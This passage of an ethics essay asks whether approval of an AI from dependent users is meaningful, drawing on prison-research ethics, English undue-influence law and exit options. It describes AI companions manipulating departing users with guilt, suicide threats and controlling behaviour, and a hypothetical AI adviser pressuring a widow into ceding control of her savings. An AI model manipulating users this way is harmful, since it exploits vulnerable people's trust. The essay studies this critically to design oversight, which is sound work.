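The interviews can't show how many prisoners the pressure kept out, because everyone interviewed had enrolled in research. Christopher's co-author Charles Lidz calls the sample biased for this reason in the Hastings Center's *How Can Research with Prisoners Be Done Ethically?* He estimates that only about 15 of the 800 to 900 interviews he and his colleagues have done were with people who had refused to be in a study.

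In the same interviews, 46 of the 55 prisoners said they had enrolled because they had few alternatives in prison or were dissatisfied with the treatment it offered. Keramet Reiter, a criminologist at the University of California, Irvine, raised a different objection, telling Evans that nobody can sensibly discuss coercion until prisoners have basic necessities. Christopher replied that coercion requires a threat, and that poor prison healthcare is a separate problem from research ethics. Lidz agrees, and thinks researchers should answer for how they treat people rather than for the whole prison system.

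A researcher who didn't cause the lack of healthcare and threatens nobody does not coerce the people who join a trial, but their need for care still makes their acceptance poor evidence that the trial is good. Christopher's defence applies less easily to the district's council, because it owes residents the housing and care that the AI allocates. If residents approve of the AI because they have no other way to get these things, the council is partly responsible for the pressure on them.

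An earlier study of 70 prisoners led to a similar dispute. Christopher, Stein and Johnson (2016), in *Exploitation of prisoners in clinical research*, found that a minority agreed with statements suggesting exploitation, and that all but one thought prisoners should have greater access to research. However, Reiter (2021), in *Does a Public Health Crisis Justify More Research with Incarcerated People?*, points out that 37 of the 70 agreed that joining a study was the only way to get the treatment they needed. She thinks that each of them probably made a rational decision that was good for them, but that they were really choosing healthcare.

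Reiter also discusses interviews that David Pyrooz and colleagues conducted in April and May 2020 with 31 prisoners in high-security segregation. The prisoners were not very worried about catching Covid-19. Reiter suggests they had little access to news and lived where showing fear can be deadly. They may have described their feelings accurately and still have been in great danger. Tenants who say they are content with their place in the district's housing queue may also be sincere, but they can't tell from their own experience whether the system has ranked them correctly.

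The Institute of Medicine's *Ethical Considerations for Research Involving Prisoners* (2007) proposed relaxing the rules that followed the Commission's work. It kept the principles of respect and justice but argued that regulators had focused too narrowly on consent. Prisoners who met the Institute's committee wanted access to research and said they would feel free to refuse. The report recommended weighing the risks and benefits of each study. Medical trials would normally need some prior evidence that the treatment was safe and effective, and prisoners could make up no more than half of the subjects. This limit is a useful check that does not depend on what prisoners say, because researchers must find at least as many willing subjects outside prison.

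Lidz goes further and calls informed consent a ritual that is valuable as a sign of respect but doesn't protect research subjects. So the people who want more research in prisons also hesitate to rely on consent alone. Reiter disagrees with them mainly about whether the other protections would work. She told Evans that federal regulators were already sending a surprising number of violation letters each year under the stricter rules.

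In the most recent of these studies, *Perceptions of persons deprived of liberty regarding tuberculosis vaccine research*, Pires, Liu and colleagues (2025) held focus groups with 91 people in seven Brazilian prisons. Many said they would be willing to join a vaccine trial, and one woman said it was her own decision "even though I'm incarcerated". Participants wanted clear information and someone who would take responsibility if the vaccine harmed them. One man would accept only a trial that was also open to people outside prison. Another described threats to take away prisoners' visits if they refused Covid-19 vaccination.

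Prison staff had chosen whom to invite, and Pires and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have said what they thought the researchers or the group wanted to hear. These pressures make the general willingness less convincing, but they make the man's report about visits more convincing, because he had reasons to keep quiet about it.

### The charge of paternalism

Adult prisoners told the Commission that they wanted to take part in research, but it advised the government not to allow this until conditions in the prisons improved. The prisoners had no power to make those improvements, and they would lose the income while they waited. This looks like paternalism, which means overriding people's choices for their own good.

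Some prisoners made the complaint in court. *Protection of Human Subjects; Prisoners Used as Subjects in Research* (1980), from the FDA, the US drug regulator, presented new restrictions as a way of implementing the Commission's recommendations. Two months later four prisoners at Jackson sued to challenge the restrictions, and the FDA suspended the rule the following year. Suing the government takes much more effort than answering a visitor's question, so the lawsuit is strong evidence that these four meant what they said, though it doesn't show that they had acceptable alternatives.

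Prisoners may also have lost access to useful treatment. The Institute of Medicine cites an estimate that only about 15% of American institutions doing clinical research in the late 1990s included prisoners. In 1997 New York's prisons held an estimated 9,456 people with HIV, of whom 8 were in clinical trials. The Commission's recommendations don't fully explain this, because they set much lighter conditions for research likely to improve a prisoner's own health. The Institute suggests that people came to see all prison research as equally suspect.

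The Commission objected to conditions that the authorities controlled, and did not claim to know prisoners' interests better than they did. It said that if those conditions improved, respect for prisoners would favour letting them take part. But if conditions never improve and a trial is closed, a man who joined it because he couldn't afford soap loses his wages and still can't buy soap. Allan Lawson of the Prisoners' Rights Council of Pennsylvania told the Commission that a truly voluntary decision was impossible in the prisons of the time, but his organisation would still have allowed some research, with safeguards, until prisoners had other ways to earn money. It seems better to provide those other ways to earn money before ending the research.

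The charge is weaker when it concerns how to interpret approval of an AI. The council can let a resident use the system, praise it and campaign for it without treating her praise as a mandate, and she loses no service as a result. But she may reasonably feel insulted if officials tell her that her opinion doesn't count because she is dependent. A council could also abuse the argument to dismiss any popular arrangement it disliked. It should at least publish what residents said, explain which conditions were missing and set a date for supplying them.

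### Conditions for an AI that people depend on

Each of the Commission's safeguards has a counterpart in the district.

| Safeguard for prisoners | Condition on the district's AI |
|---|---|
| Private communication with outsiders | Residents can reach the overseer, lawyers and journalists through channels that the AI neither carries nor records |
| Grievance committee with elected prisoners | A body that includes elected residents can reverse the AI's decisions |
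| Adequate living conditions | Nobody needs to rate the AI, or rate it well, to get a decent home, benefits or care |
| Other work at comparable pay | Residents can get the same services in another way at similar cost and effort |
| No link to parole | Ratings and complaints have no effect on allocation, and residents have good reason to believe this |
| Inspection by an accrediting office | Independent auditors can examine the AI and its records whenever they choose |
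| Burden of proof on researchers | Anyone who relies on residents' approval must first show that the other conditions hold |

Of these, separating ratings from allocation is probably the hardest. Jackson kept research participation out of a prisoner's official record so the parole board could not see it. Deleting the ratings from a tenant's file may not be enough, because an AI that reads her messages could infer what she thinks of it. An auditor could test for this by submitting pairs of invented applications that differ only in that one applicant has a history of complaints. If the system places the complainers lower over several hundred pairs, the separation has failed.

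Residents also have to know that the separation works. A lawyer from the American Civil Liberties Union warned the Commission that prisoners might believe research would bring earlier release, whatever the official policy was. Publishing the auditor's results would help. Pires and colleagues want prison administrations to sign a legally binding promise that refusing a trial will not affect a prisoner's sentence, parole or visits. A similar promise from the council about housing and care, with compensation for anyone it penalised, might also help.

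The burden of proof matters because coercion is hard to prove from outside. If critics had to prove that residents were afraid, the 92% approval would be accepted whenever residents hid their fear well. Under the Commission's rule, the councillors would have to show that residents could safely have answered otherwise. But if the rule were applied rigidly, it could require so much evidence that no approval would ever count. The evidence required should increase with the stakes of the decision. A supplier that uses ratings to improve the wording of appointment reminders should need much less evidence than a council that uses them to renew the AI's control over people's homes.

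### Where the comparison with prison fails

The prisoners at Jackson were judging a research programme run largely by drug companies, while the prison held power over their daily lives. They praised the research and attacked the prison in the same conversation. Residents of the district are judging the system that holds power over them. This makes it harder for them to be candid, and means the reassuring signs at Jackson may have no equivalent in the district.

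A rating may also reveal less about a person's preferences than joining a drug trial does, because a tenant gives up nothing by tapping five stars. A man who lets a company test a drug on him accepts some discomfort and risk, which shows at least that he prefers the trial to his other options.

Halting the activity until conditions improved made some sense for phase 1 tests, because researchers could recruit other subjects. Applying the same rule to the AI itself could do great harm, because people would miss appointments and lose benefits while officials argued. The council would do better to keep the service running under human supervision and suspend only its own reliance on the approval figures.

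The council has one advantage over the Commission. Auditors with full access to an AI can repeat its decisions as often as they like, changing one detail at a time to find out what influenced them. Nobody can rerun a parole hearing this way, and visitors to a prison see only what officials are doing that day.

The comparison with prisoners is weakest for people who aren't confined or deprived. Someone with a comfortable home, a good doctor and a working complaints line may still talk to an AI companion every evening and take its advice about money and friends. The safeguards for prisoners would require few changes to her situation, even if the companion had talked her into approving of it.

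## Undue influence and what it would ask of an AI

For more than two centuries, English courts have set aside agreements that people made sincerely but under undue influence, meaning that someone misused their trust or dependence. In these cases, judges ask how the person came to want what she agreed to.

In research ethics, "undue influence" mostly means an excessive reward, such as the high pay for prisoners that worried the National Commission. In law, a person can be under undue influence even if nobody has offered her anything.

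### How the presumption works

The leading modern statement comes from the House of Lords, in *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge* (2001), when it was still the UK's highest court. Lord Nicholls, who gave the main opinion, described two forms of undue influence. Actual undue influence consists of overt pressure, such as an unlawful threat, and overlaps heavily with coercion. The person who complains of it has to prove it. Presumed undue influence grows out of a relationship, and a court can infer it without direct evidence of pressure, as follows:

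1. The person who complains shows that she trusted the other party to look after her interests, or that he had gained some ascendancy over her. A patient or a solicitor's client can skip this step, because courts always treat doctors and solicitors as having influence.
2. She shows that the transaction calls for explanation, because ordinary motives such as friendship or charity do not readily account for it.
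3. The court infers that he abused his influence, unless he produces evidence against this.
4. He can rebut the inference by showing that she decided freely, most often by proving that she had independent advice.

The National Commission wanted researchers to carry the burden of proof from the start. English courts shift the burden only after these first two steps, and even then the judge decides on all the evidence.

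In *Hammond v Osborn* (2002), the England and Wales Court of Appeal applied the presumption to a helper who had probably meant well. Dennis Pritler, a retired teacher of 73, depended on a neighbour, Susan Osborn, who shopped and cooked for him. From his hospital bed he told her to cash in his investments and keep the money. The gift came to £297,005, nearly 92% of his liquid assets, and the sale left him facing a tax bill of almost £50,000. She asked whether he was sure, but never told him the amount. The trial judge found her essentially truthful and let the gift stand. The Court of Appeal set it aside because Pritler had not given it full and informed thought.

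The presumption of undue influence is useful for judging an AI because nobody may be able to say what the AI was aiming at. Gervais and Nay (2026) argue in *The Phantom Agent* that legal intent has never been a simple report on someone's inner state, and that courts routinely infer or impute it. With the presumption, an overseer can avoid the question of intent altogether. She needs to know whether the user trusted the AI, whether what the user agreed to is hard to explain, and what the user knew.

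Judges have not settled whether undue influence requires wrongdoing. Lord Nicholls wrote that it means someone has misused influence. In *Hammond*, the court relied on an older view that judges step in as a matter of public policy, whether or not the recipient did anything wrong. If misuse is essential, an AI's developer could rebut the presumption by showing that the AI's advice was candid, but if the user's independence matters instead, the developer would need evidence that the user decided independently. Independence seems more important when judging whether a user's approval is good evidence, because a user who would never contradict her adviser will approve of both good and bad advice, however honest the adviser is.

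### Miss Allcard and the sisterhood

The view that the court relied on in *Hammond* comes from *Allcard v Skinner*, an 1887 case about a nun that Allen (2022) recounts. In 1868 a priest introduced Miss Allcard, then 26, to an Anglican sisterhood in London that cared for the poor. She joined formally in 1870 and came under its vow of poverty and rule of obedience. From 1871 she gave the Mother Superior large parts of the fortune she had inherited from her father. The sisterhood's rules barred her from seeking outside advice without the Mother Superior's consent. In 1879 she left and became a Roman Catholic, and in 1885 she sued to recover £10,171, roughly £1.3 million in 2020 money.

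The first judge, Mr Justice Kekewich, ruled against her. The Spectator reported in February 1887 that he considered her a free agent because she was unusually intelligent, had taken good though not legal advice, and had gone on signing cheques for years. Her brother, a barrister, had advised her, and she had known about the vows before she joined.

The Court of Appeal considered only two gifts of railway stock from 1874, and looked at Miss Allcard's situation when she made them. The judges accepted that nobody had pressed her to join or to give, and that the Mother Superior had taken nothing for herself. But by 1874 Miss Allcard had promised to obey the Mother Superior, who received the gifts, and she could not freely consult anyone else. The judges therefore presumed undue influence, and the Mother Superior could not rebut the presumption.

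Allen criticises Kekewich for judging the relationship by its beginning. Overseers of an AI could easily make the same mistake. A user may read the terms carefully and take advice before she signs up, but that would be little evidence that the approval she gives after three years of daily conversation is genuine.

Few AI systems forbid their users to take outside advice, but an AI companion can discourage it. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) reports that companions claimed to need their users and made their love conditional on how much the users invested in the relationship. When one participant's parents did not want her to go to a concert, her companion told her they might not understand how precious the experience was to her. The remark was mild and may have been true, but a user who hears such things every week might stop asking her parents for advice, which would leave her with nearly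 as little outside advice as Miss Allcard had.

Miss Allcard still lost her appeal. Two of the three judges held that she had waited too long, because she had been free of the sisterhood for about six years before she sued. When someone is free to object and knows the facts, a long silence can count as acceptance. For the same reason, approval from an AI's former users deserves extra weight.

But her silence may be weaker evidence than the judges thought. According to The Spectator, her first Catholic director had dissuaded her from reclaiming the money, so she may have exchanged one spiritual adviser for another. Anyone interviewing an AI's former users should therefore find out whom they consult now. Someone who has moved to a second AI may have got her opinion of the first from the second.

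### What a bank must do before it relies on a signature

*Etridge* combined eight cases in which a wife had offered her share of the family home as security for the debts of her husband or his company. The banks had not influenced the wives, but they wanted to rely on signatures that the husbands might have obtained improperly. The council in the fictional district is in a similar position if it relies on approval that its AI may have obtained improperly. The council has less excuse than a bank because it chose the AI.

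The House of Lords ruled that a bank must take precautions whenever a wife offers to guarantee her husband's debts, even if it has no reason to suspect him. It does not have to investigate the marriage, which would be intrusive, expensive and usually inconclusive. If it relies on a solicitor's advice to her, it must write to her directly, explain that the advice is meant to stop her from disputing the agreement later, and ask her to name a solicitor. It must also send the solicitor the financial details. The solicitor then meets her without her husband and, in plain language:

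- explains the documents and what could follow, including bankruptcy and the loss of her home;
- tells her how much she could owe, and that the bank might increase the loan or change its terms without asking her;
- makes clear that the decision is hers alone; and
- checks whether she wants to go ahead, or would prefer him to negotiate better terms.

The Lords spelled this out because some of the advice in these cases had been so perfunctory that the wives' lawyers called the system a charade. They admitted that good advice would not prevent all undue influence, since a wife can fully understand a document and still sign it because her husband has worn her down.

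The same precautions can apply outside marriage. An earlier court had applied them to a junior employee who guaranteed her employer's overdraft without limit. *Undue Influence* (Hill, 2025) describes *Waller-Edwards v One Savings Bank*, in which the UK Supreme Court applied them in June 2025 to a joint loan used partly to pay one partner's debts.

A council that followed *Etridge* would write to residents itself and tell them that it planned to use their answers to renew the AI's mandate. It would pay for someone independent to explain what renewal meant for them. A resident who thought she was rating last week's repair might answer differently once she knew how the council would use her answer.

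### An AI adviser that takes over someone's money

A California statute that took effect in 2014 defines undue influence as excessive persuasion that overcomes a person's free will and results in inequity (FindLaw, *California Code, Welfare and Institutions Code*). Courts must consider the victim's vulnerability, the influencer's apparent authority, the tactics used and the fairness of the result. An unfair result alone does not prove undue influence. A judge can find undue influence even if one of these four factors is missing, according to Quinn and Heisler's training presentation *Undue Influence* (2019). In probate cases, the definition supplements the older case law without replacing it, according to the California Legislature's *CA AB140*.

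Suppose Maria, a widow with £240,000 in savings, has talked to an AI adviser every evening for two years. She asks the adviser whether she should let it control her money. It recommends that she do so, and she signs the authorisation. Three months later she gives the adviser five stars.

| Criterion | Signs listed in the statute | Maria's case |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Emotional distress, isolation, dependency, and whether the influencer knew | She is grieving, and has told the AI that she has nobody else to ask |
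| Apparent authority | Standing as an expert, care provider or fiduciary | The app presents itself as an expert financial adviser |
| Tactics | Affection, haste, secrecy, control of information | The AI says that it worries about her and urges her to sign by Friday |
| Fairness of the result | Cost to the victim, value received, departure from earlier intentions | Her fees rise from £120 to £2,400 a year, and she used to check every payment herself |

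On these facts, the case for undue influence is strong. It would be much weaker if the AI had set out the fees, suggested that Maria talk to her daughter, and let the matter rest for a month. She would be just as lonely and the AI would seem just as expert, but it would not have used improper tactics. The higher fee might also have an innocent explanation if human managers charge about the same.

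Dependence like Maria's can develop without anyone planning it. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classifies 54 of 695 cases as unhealthy emotional or cognitive dependency. It finds that repeated conversation is enough to produce emotional dependency, and that users can also come to rely on an agent's judgement when it acts more independently. Trust and loneliness can also occur together. In *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of AI companions, some participants came to treat their companions' advice as consistently reliable, and one was sad to be confiding in an AI because "it feels like I have no one else". Sharma and colleagues rate reliance as moderate when a user has difficulty functioning without the AI.

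Maria has approved twice, and an overseer should examine each approval separately. The AI may have persuaded her to give the authorisation. She gave the five stars after three months in which she probably learned from the AI itself how her savings were doing, so they may show only that its reports were positive. Her rating would be more informative if her bank sent her a statement directly.

In *Etridge*, Lord Nicholls thought it impossible to investigate what a husband and wife say to each other at home. An investigator in Maria's case would have a great advantage over the judges in *Etridge*, because her adviser has probably kept a record of every conversation. With her permission, the investigator could read how it persuaded her.

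### Who could give independent advice

Lord Nicholls adopted a description of independent advice from a 1911 judgment. The adviser must be "free from any taint of the relationship" and from any interest that might affect the decision, and must clearly explain the nature and consequences of the act. The adviser does not have to approve of it. Maria may still choose the arrangement after hearing that it is unwise. A solicitor should refuse to continue acting only when it is glaringly obvious that someone is grievously wronging the client.

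A warning from an adviser who stands to benefit does not replace independent advice. Allen describes an Australian case in which a woman gave her family home, worth $87,000, to a Hare Krishna community. The community's founders had told her that the gift was too large and that she had misunderstood their teaching on giving. The judge still found undue influence, though he did not find that the founders had behaved improperly. Similarly, an AI that tells Maria to consider consulting a professional has not given her independent advice.

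A second AI from the same developer would normally fail the test. The developer earns £2,400 a year if Maria agrees, so it has an interest in what the second AI tells her. If it trained both systems on the same ratings, they may also share blind spots, and the second could repeat the first one's mistake without detecting it.

*Etridge* offers a possible reply, because the Lords allowed the husband's own solicitor to advise the wife. They reasoned that a separate solicitor would add to the cost and that some wives would be happier with a familiar one. They also relied on the solicitor's professional duties. When he advises the wife, he owes his duties to her alone and must stop if another interest might inhibit his advice, and she can sue him if he is negligent. A second AI offers none of these assurances unless its developer accepts similar duties. The cost argument is also weak here, since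 Maria could consult a rival company's AI for very little.

A rival's AI would have no stake in the fee, though its developer might like to win Maria as a customer. An overseer could test it on invented clients. If it advised handing over control in 40 out of 50 cases where this would plainly be a mistake, its advice to Maria would be worth little. The test should also include clients who would benefit, because an adviser that warns everyone is also unhelpful.

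A human adviser with no connection to the developer seems safest when the stakes are high, as long as he does not ask the same AI to draft his advice. He also needs to speak to Maria alone. If the AI reads her email, it will know about the appointment and can change her mind afterwards, so she should suspend its access until she has decided.

### Whether the doctrine fits an AI

Paterson and Bant (2026), in *The undue influence of AI assistants, agents and companions*, point out that courts generally apply the doctrine of undue influence to influence between humans, whereas an AI is not sentient and pursues purposes that humans define. Scholars disagree about how far courts could extend the doctrine. Marco Rizzi and Natalie Skead explored whether it could cover contracts formed by algorithms in LexisNexis' *Journal of Equity Volume 14 Part 3*. Keren (2023), in *The Unbearable Narrowness of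 Undue Influence*, wants courts to use it against every kind of contractual manipulation, including digital manipulation.

Faraoni (2024), in *A Contract Law Perspective on Manipulative Persuasive Technology*, argues that undue influence does not cover the manipulation that worries him most, in which systems collect data about a person and steer her choices without her noticing. She does not know she is dealing with anything, so she has no relationship with the system and has placed no trust in it. He would prefer a new rule that lets courts examine the motive behind a contract when an AI has manipulated someone into it.

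Faraoni seems right about hidden systems, but Maria knows her adviser well and trusts it. Clare Huntington, a law professor quoted in Columbia University's *The Law of Attachment*, thinks regulation should treat AI companionship as a new kind of relationship, because people experience it as real. In *AI Fiduciaries and the Law* (2026), Marks argues that an AI can create a relationship of trust through its own speech and the way it presents itself. The company that deploys it would then owe the user loyalty, care and confidentiality, and could not use its standard terms to escape these duties. Whether the duties arise would depend on how the company designs and markets the system, how the system presents itself, and how people actually rely on it.

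This approach puts the burden of proof on the deployer, who can meet it because it holds the conversation records and knows how the system makes money. Maria may remember only that the advice sounded kind. A deployer acting in good faith would suffer no hardship from losing an approval that its AI had obtained improperly. Kekewich said that if he had found undue influence over Miss Allcard, he would have ordered even innocent holders to return her property. An overseer could similarly discard the approval and ask again under better conditions, without blaming anyone.

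### Control that continues after the signature

Courts examine a gift or a signature made on a particular day, but an AI that manages someone's money acts continually. Dennis Pritler's case shows how overseers can pick out the events that deserve scrutiny in such an arrangement. He had signed a mandate that let Susan Osborn draw on his account, and nobody complained about the small cheques she wrote for food and bills, but she later used the same mandate to sign a cheque to herself for £33,000. For an AI, the events to examine would include the first authorisation, each new power, each renewal and any unusual payment to the developer.

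Control that grows in small steps is harder to deal with. Faraoni objects that the doctrine ignores purchases of modest value, because they don't call for explanation. Suppose Maria lets her AI spend up to £100 without asking her, and every week it persuades her to raise the limit by 3%. No single increase looks odd, but after two years the limit is more than £2,100. California's courts can consider how far a result departs from what the person originally intended, which suggests comparing the current limit with the one Maria first chose. A rule requiring fresh independent advice each time the limit doubled would apply about twice a year.

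Some influence involves no transaction for a court to set aside. Tech Policy Press' *UK Laws Do Not Provide Effective Protection from Chatbot Harms* describes a hypothetical companion chatbot that gradually shifts a user's political views towards intolerance. But if someone later wants to use her views, for example by counting her support for giving the AI more power, the overseer can treat that use as the transaction and examine how the AI shaped those views.

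### Trust that needs no excuse

If overseers suspected every trusted adviser, they would condemn much useful reliance. Lord Nicholls thought it would be absurd to presume undue influence whenever a child gives a parent a birthday present or a patient agrees to pay a doctor's reasonable fee. Courts therefore require both a relationship of trust and a transaction that calls for explanation before presuming undue influence, and the worse the transaction is for the vulnerable person, the better the explanation must be. A five-star rating from someone who lets an AI remind her about bills needs no explanation, but it would be harder to understand why residents agreed to let the district's AI allocate housing permanently, with no right of appeal.

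The Lords also set a much lower threshold for requiring precautions than for inferring abuse. A bank must take precautions whenever a wife guarantees her husband's debts, even though such guarantees are not in general evidence that the husband has behaved badly. Overseers could likewise offer people independent advice whenever they plan to use those people's approval to extend an AI's power, and presume undue influence only when the approval is hard to explain. The precautions should still be light. The Lords refused to make solicitors certify that each wife was free of undue influence, partly because the questions would outrage many wives.

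The standard of ordinary motives could fail if an AI influences nearly everyone. Lord Nicholls observed that wives frequently sign these guarantees, often for good reasons, so a signature is not suspicious in itself. If most people hand their finances to an AI because their AI advised it, both doing so and approving of it will come to look ordinary. In the district, where 92% approve, a resident who objects looks more unusual than one who agrees. An overseer would need answers from similar people who have never used the system, or answers the residents gave before it arrived, to judge what people would ordinarily want.

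## Whether people could refuse or leave

Hume's *Of the Original Contract* (1748) rejects the common philosophical argument that people consent to a government by staying in its territory. Hume says a poor peasant who knows no foreign language and lives on small daily wages has no free choice to leave. He compares the peasant to a man who was carried aboard a ship while asleep and stays only because he "must leap into the ocean, and perish, the moment he leaves her". The man may think the captain is excellent, but he would also stay under a terrible one, so his staying is not evidence of approval or consent.

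According to Pomona College's notes on this passage, Hume also thought it absurd to infer consent from someone who believes he was born owing allegiance, because such a person doesn't think he has a choice. Even if the council had kept a staffed housing office open, a tenant in the district could be in the same position if she assumed that the AI was now the only way to get a home.

The philosopher Serena Olsaretti defines non-voluntary choice in a way that covers both cases. According to a review of her book in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, she calls a choice non-voluntary if someone makes it because there is no acceptable alternative, judged by an objective standard. In the book, *Liberty, Desert and the Market* (2004), she argues that choices can be non-voluntary without coercion. The tenant's choice to use the AI is therefore non-voluntary if she makes it because she would otherwise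 be homeless, even if nobody threatens her.

On Olsaretti's definition, whether a choice is voluntary depends on why the person made it as well as what alternatives they had. Suppose the tenant's neighbour also has no other way to get a home, but would choose the AI anyway because it answers his questions at midnight and never loses his papers. His use of the AI is voluntary and the tenant's is not, although the council's records would look the same for both. The council could see the difference if it gave them both an acceptable alternative.

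Olsaretti, in *The Concept of Voluntariness*, judges whether an option is acceptable by its effect on well-being. She accepts a critic's point that people's beliefs about their options matter too, and argues that an option's moral character can also matter. If the tenant could move to another town only by leaving her sick father alone, she might have a comfortable place to go but no acceptable alternative.

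A non-voluntary choice can still be good, and consent to it can be valid, as with the appendicitis patient. But his consent is weak evidence that his surgeon is good.

*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) draws on the economist Albert Hirschman, who in 1970 described two responses to an organisation that is getting worse. People can leave (exit) or complain (voice). A supplier has more reason to answer complaints from people who could leave. But the people who care most about quality may leave first, which raises approval among those who remain even if the service does not improve. If 700 of an AI's 1,000 users approve of it and 200 of the 300 critics leave, approval rises from 70% to 87.5% without anyone changing their mind. An overseer therefore has to count the people who left.

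### Five conditions for a real exit

An exit option is a known, affordable and tolerable way to refuse or leave an arrangement without penalty. It also has to stay open if approval is to mean much over time. In more detail:

- People know that they can leave, and how.
- They can afford to leave, in money, time and effort.
- They would end up somewhere tolerable, with their basic needs met.
- Nobody penalises them for leaving. They lose the AI's help, but nothing else.
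- They will still be able to leave next year, when they may depend on the AI more.

People can be free to leave and still have no acceptable alternative. *The Physical Basis of Voluntary Trade* (2024) uses an example from the novel *Catch-22*, in which Milo Minderbinder raises the price of food in his mess halls until the men must hand over all their pay or starve. The paper concludes that a guaranteed basic income is the most effective way to give people an exit in a modern economy. Money would help someone replace an AI tutor with a human one, but it would help the district's tenants less if the council owned most of the cheap housing.

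Suppose a school teaches mathematics with an AI tutor but also offers a class with a teacher, a young woman talks to an AI companion every night, and the district's residents can use one staffed office in the next town.

| Condition | AI tutor | AI companion | District's AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | The school tells every family about the class | She knows how to delete the app | Few residents have heard of the office |
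| Affordable | The class is free and in school hours | Deleting the app is free, but she can't take two years of conversations with her | The office is a long bus ride away and opens only on weekday mornings |
| Tolerable | The class covers the same syllabus | It depends on whether she has anyone else to talk to | Applications take five months instead of three weeks |
| No penalty | Everyone takes the same exam | The companion tells her that it would suffer | Applicants who switch go to the back of the queue |
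| Stays open | Families can switch every term | She can leave on any day, if she still feels able to | The council plans to close the office in the spring |

The tutor meets all five conditions, so a family's decision to keep it is reasonable evidence that the family likes it. But the pupil may have no say in the decision. If his parents prefer the tutor because it saves them from helping with homework, his continued use isn't evidence of his own opinion.

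In the district, a failure on any one condition alone could keep people from leaving. The failures also need different remedies. The five-month wait may be only because the office has two employees, and the council could hire more. The council chose to penalize people by sending them to the back of the queue, and it could abolish that rule immediately.

Leaving often becomes harder the longer people stay. Wu cites research arguing that users who can't transfer their data become locked in by what they have already put into a service, which weakens their position when its price or terms change. Another study Wu cites found that some online stockbrokers were much harder to leave than others, which suggests that providers have some control over how hard it is to switch.

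### One person's exit and a community's

A resident with savings could leave the district next month, but the district as a whole may be unable to give up the AI if the council has dismissed everyone who knew how to allocate housing. Conversely, if the council can replace the supplier at short notice, the community has a way out even though no single resident can opt out. A resident's approval is more informative if she could leave. A referendum also means more when the community has a way out, because people can then vote against the AI without expecting chaos to follow.

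Sometimes people are free to leave but don't want to leave alone. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, used experiments with real payments to estimate what TikTok and Instagram were worth to US college students. The standard measure, which takes other people's use as given, showed that the students benefited. When the researchers also counted the harm the platforms do to non-users, the benefit became a loss. Brookings (2026) reports that almost all users in the sample would pay for access, though many wished the platforms did not exist. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), in *Product market traps in social media*, call this situation a product market trap.

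AI tutors could create the same trap. A mother might pay for one and rate it highly because her son would fall behind without it, while wishing that no child in his class had one. A survey about her own use would not reveal this, so an overseer should also ask whether she would prefer that nobody used AI tutors. The overseer would still have to interpret her answer, since the parents of the best pupils might want to ban tutors to protect their children's lead.

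One person's refusal may also achieve little. Kane (2026), in *Can Anyone Meaningfully Opt-Out of an AI-Driven Future?*, points out that someone who turns off location tracking on social media will still need it for a taxi app, and that companies can combine data from several apps to make up for the missing data. Kane sees more promise in organised resistance, such as that of Californian rideshare drivers against self-driving cars.

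### How companion apps make leaving harder

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. A language model played the user, exchanged four messages with a companion and then said that it was leaving. The researchers collected 200 replies from each app. In five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of replies were emotionally manipulative, with rates from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. Many of the manipulative replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon or that the companion would suffer. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on mental wellness, produced no manipulative replies, so a companion app can evidently respond to a goodbye without manipulation.

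The researchers had 1,161 US adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie, say goodbye and receive a randomly assigned reply. After a neutral reply, people stayed for 16 seconds on average and sent 0.23 messages. After "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing", they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. After a reply in which Jessie pretended to grab them by the arm, they stayed for 63 seconds.

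Curiosity and anger helped explain the extra messages, but enjoyment did not. The researchers also read 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply. In 75.4% of them, the participant repeated that they wanted to leave, and many people kept replying out of politeness. If Jessie's developer treated these messages as a sign of satisfaction, it would count a message telling her to let go of someone's arm as satisfaction too.

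Participants in this experiment had little at stake. They had only just met Jessie, they said goodbye because they were instructed to, and they typically lost a minute or two. So the results show that a well-timed message can delay people, but not whether it would keep them for months.

In another experiment, 1,137 people read one of the replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app on a 100-point scale. The average was 46 for a neutral reply, 74 for the arm-grabbing one and 43 for "one more thing". The most effective tactic, "one more thing", therefore caused no measurable backlash, and an overseer who relied on complaints would probably miss it.

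Leaving may be harder for people who have a long history with a companion. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* is based on interviews with 16 people from seven countries who had begun romantic relationships with AI companions as young adults. One woman's companion insulted her and tried to control what she wore. When she wanted to break up, it replied, "Please don't leave me... If you leave me, I'm gonna kill myself." She knew it was not a real person, but the threat scared her, and she is now afraid to try another AI relationship.

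Other participants described milder pressure. One woman's companion gave her such an emotional farewell that she wondered whether to keep the app. One man wanted to leave the companion app Kindroid, but went back because its characters waved and moved their faces as they talked. Another woman's companion would start arguments and block her, and she used up her free messages trying to win him back.

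The suicide threat came from a user-made character based on a mentally ill character in a book, so it may have been part of the role rather than a company's plan to keep her. The company could still have prevented its characters from making such threats. The study is too small to show how common any of this is, and the researchers recruited some people who had posted publicly about their experiences. Six of the 16 had ended their relationships, so the pressure does not stop everyone from leaving. But if the woman had stayed and given her companion five stars, the rating would not have shown whether she liked it or was afraid of what it would say next.

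### Why staying is not approving

People also have good reasons to stay, even when they wish they didn't need a companion's help. Users in *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026) valued companions that were always available, demanded little effort and spared them the guilt of burdening others, though many were also ashamed of dating an AI.

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues tested whether people can come to want an AI more while liking it less. They asked 2,028 UK adults to talk to an AI for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the AI's internal activity to produce versions ranging from cold and formal to warm and eager for friendship, and randomly assigned participants to them. They measured liking by asking after each conversation how likeable and engaging the AI was,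 and wanting by asking each week how sad people felt when their conversations ended.

In the first session, participants rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Sadness at parting rose by about 2 points a week across all versions, and somewhat faster with the warmer ones. The warmer versions made no discernible difference to people's emotional or social health.

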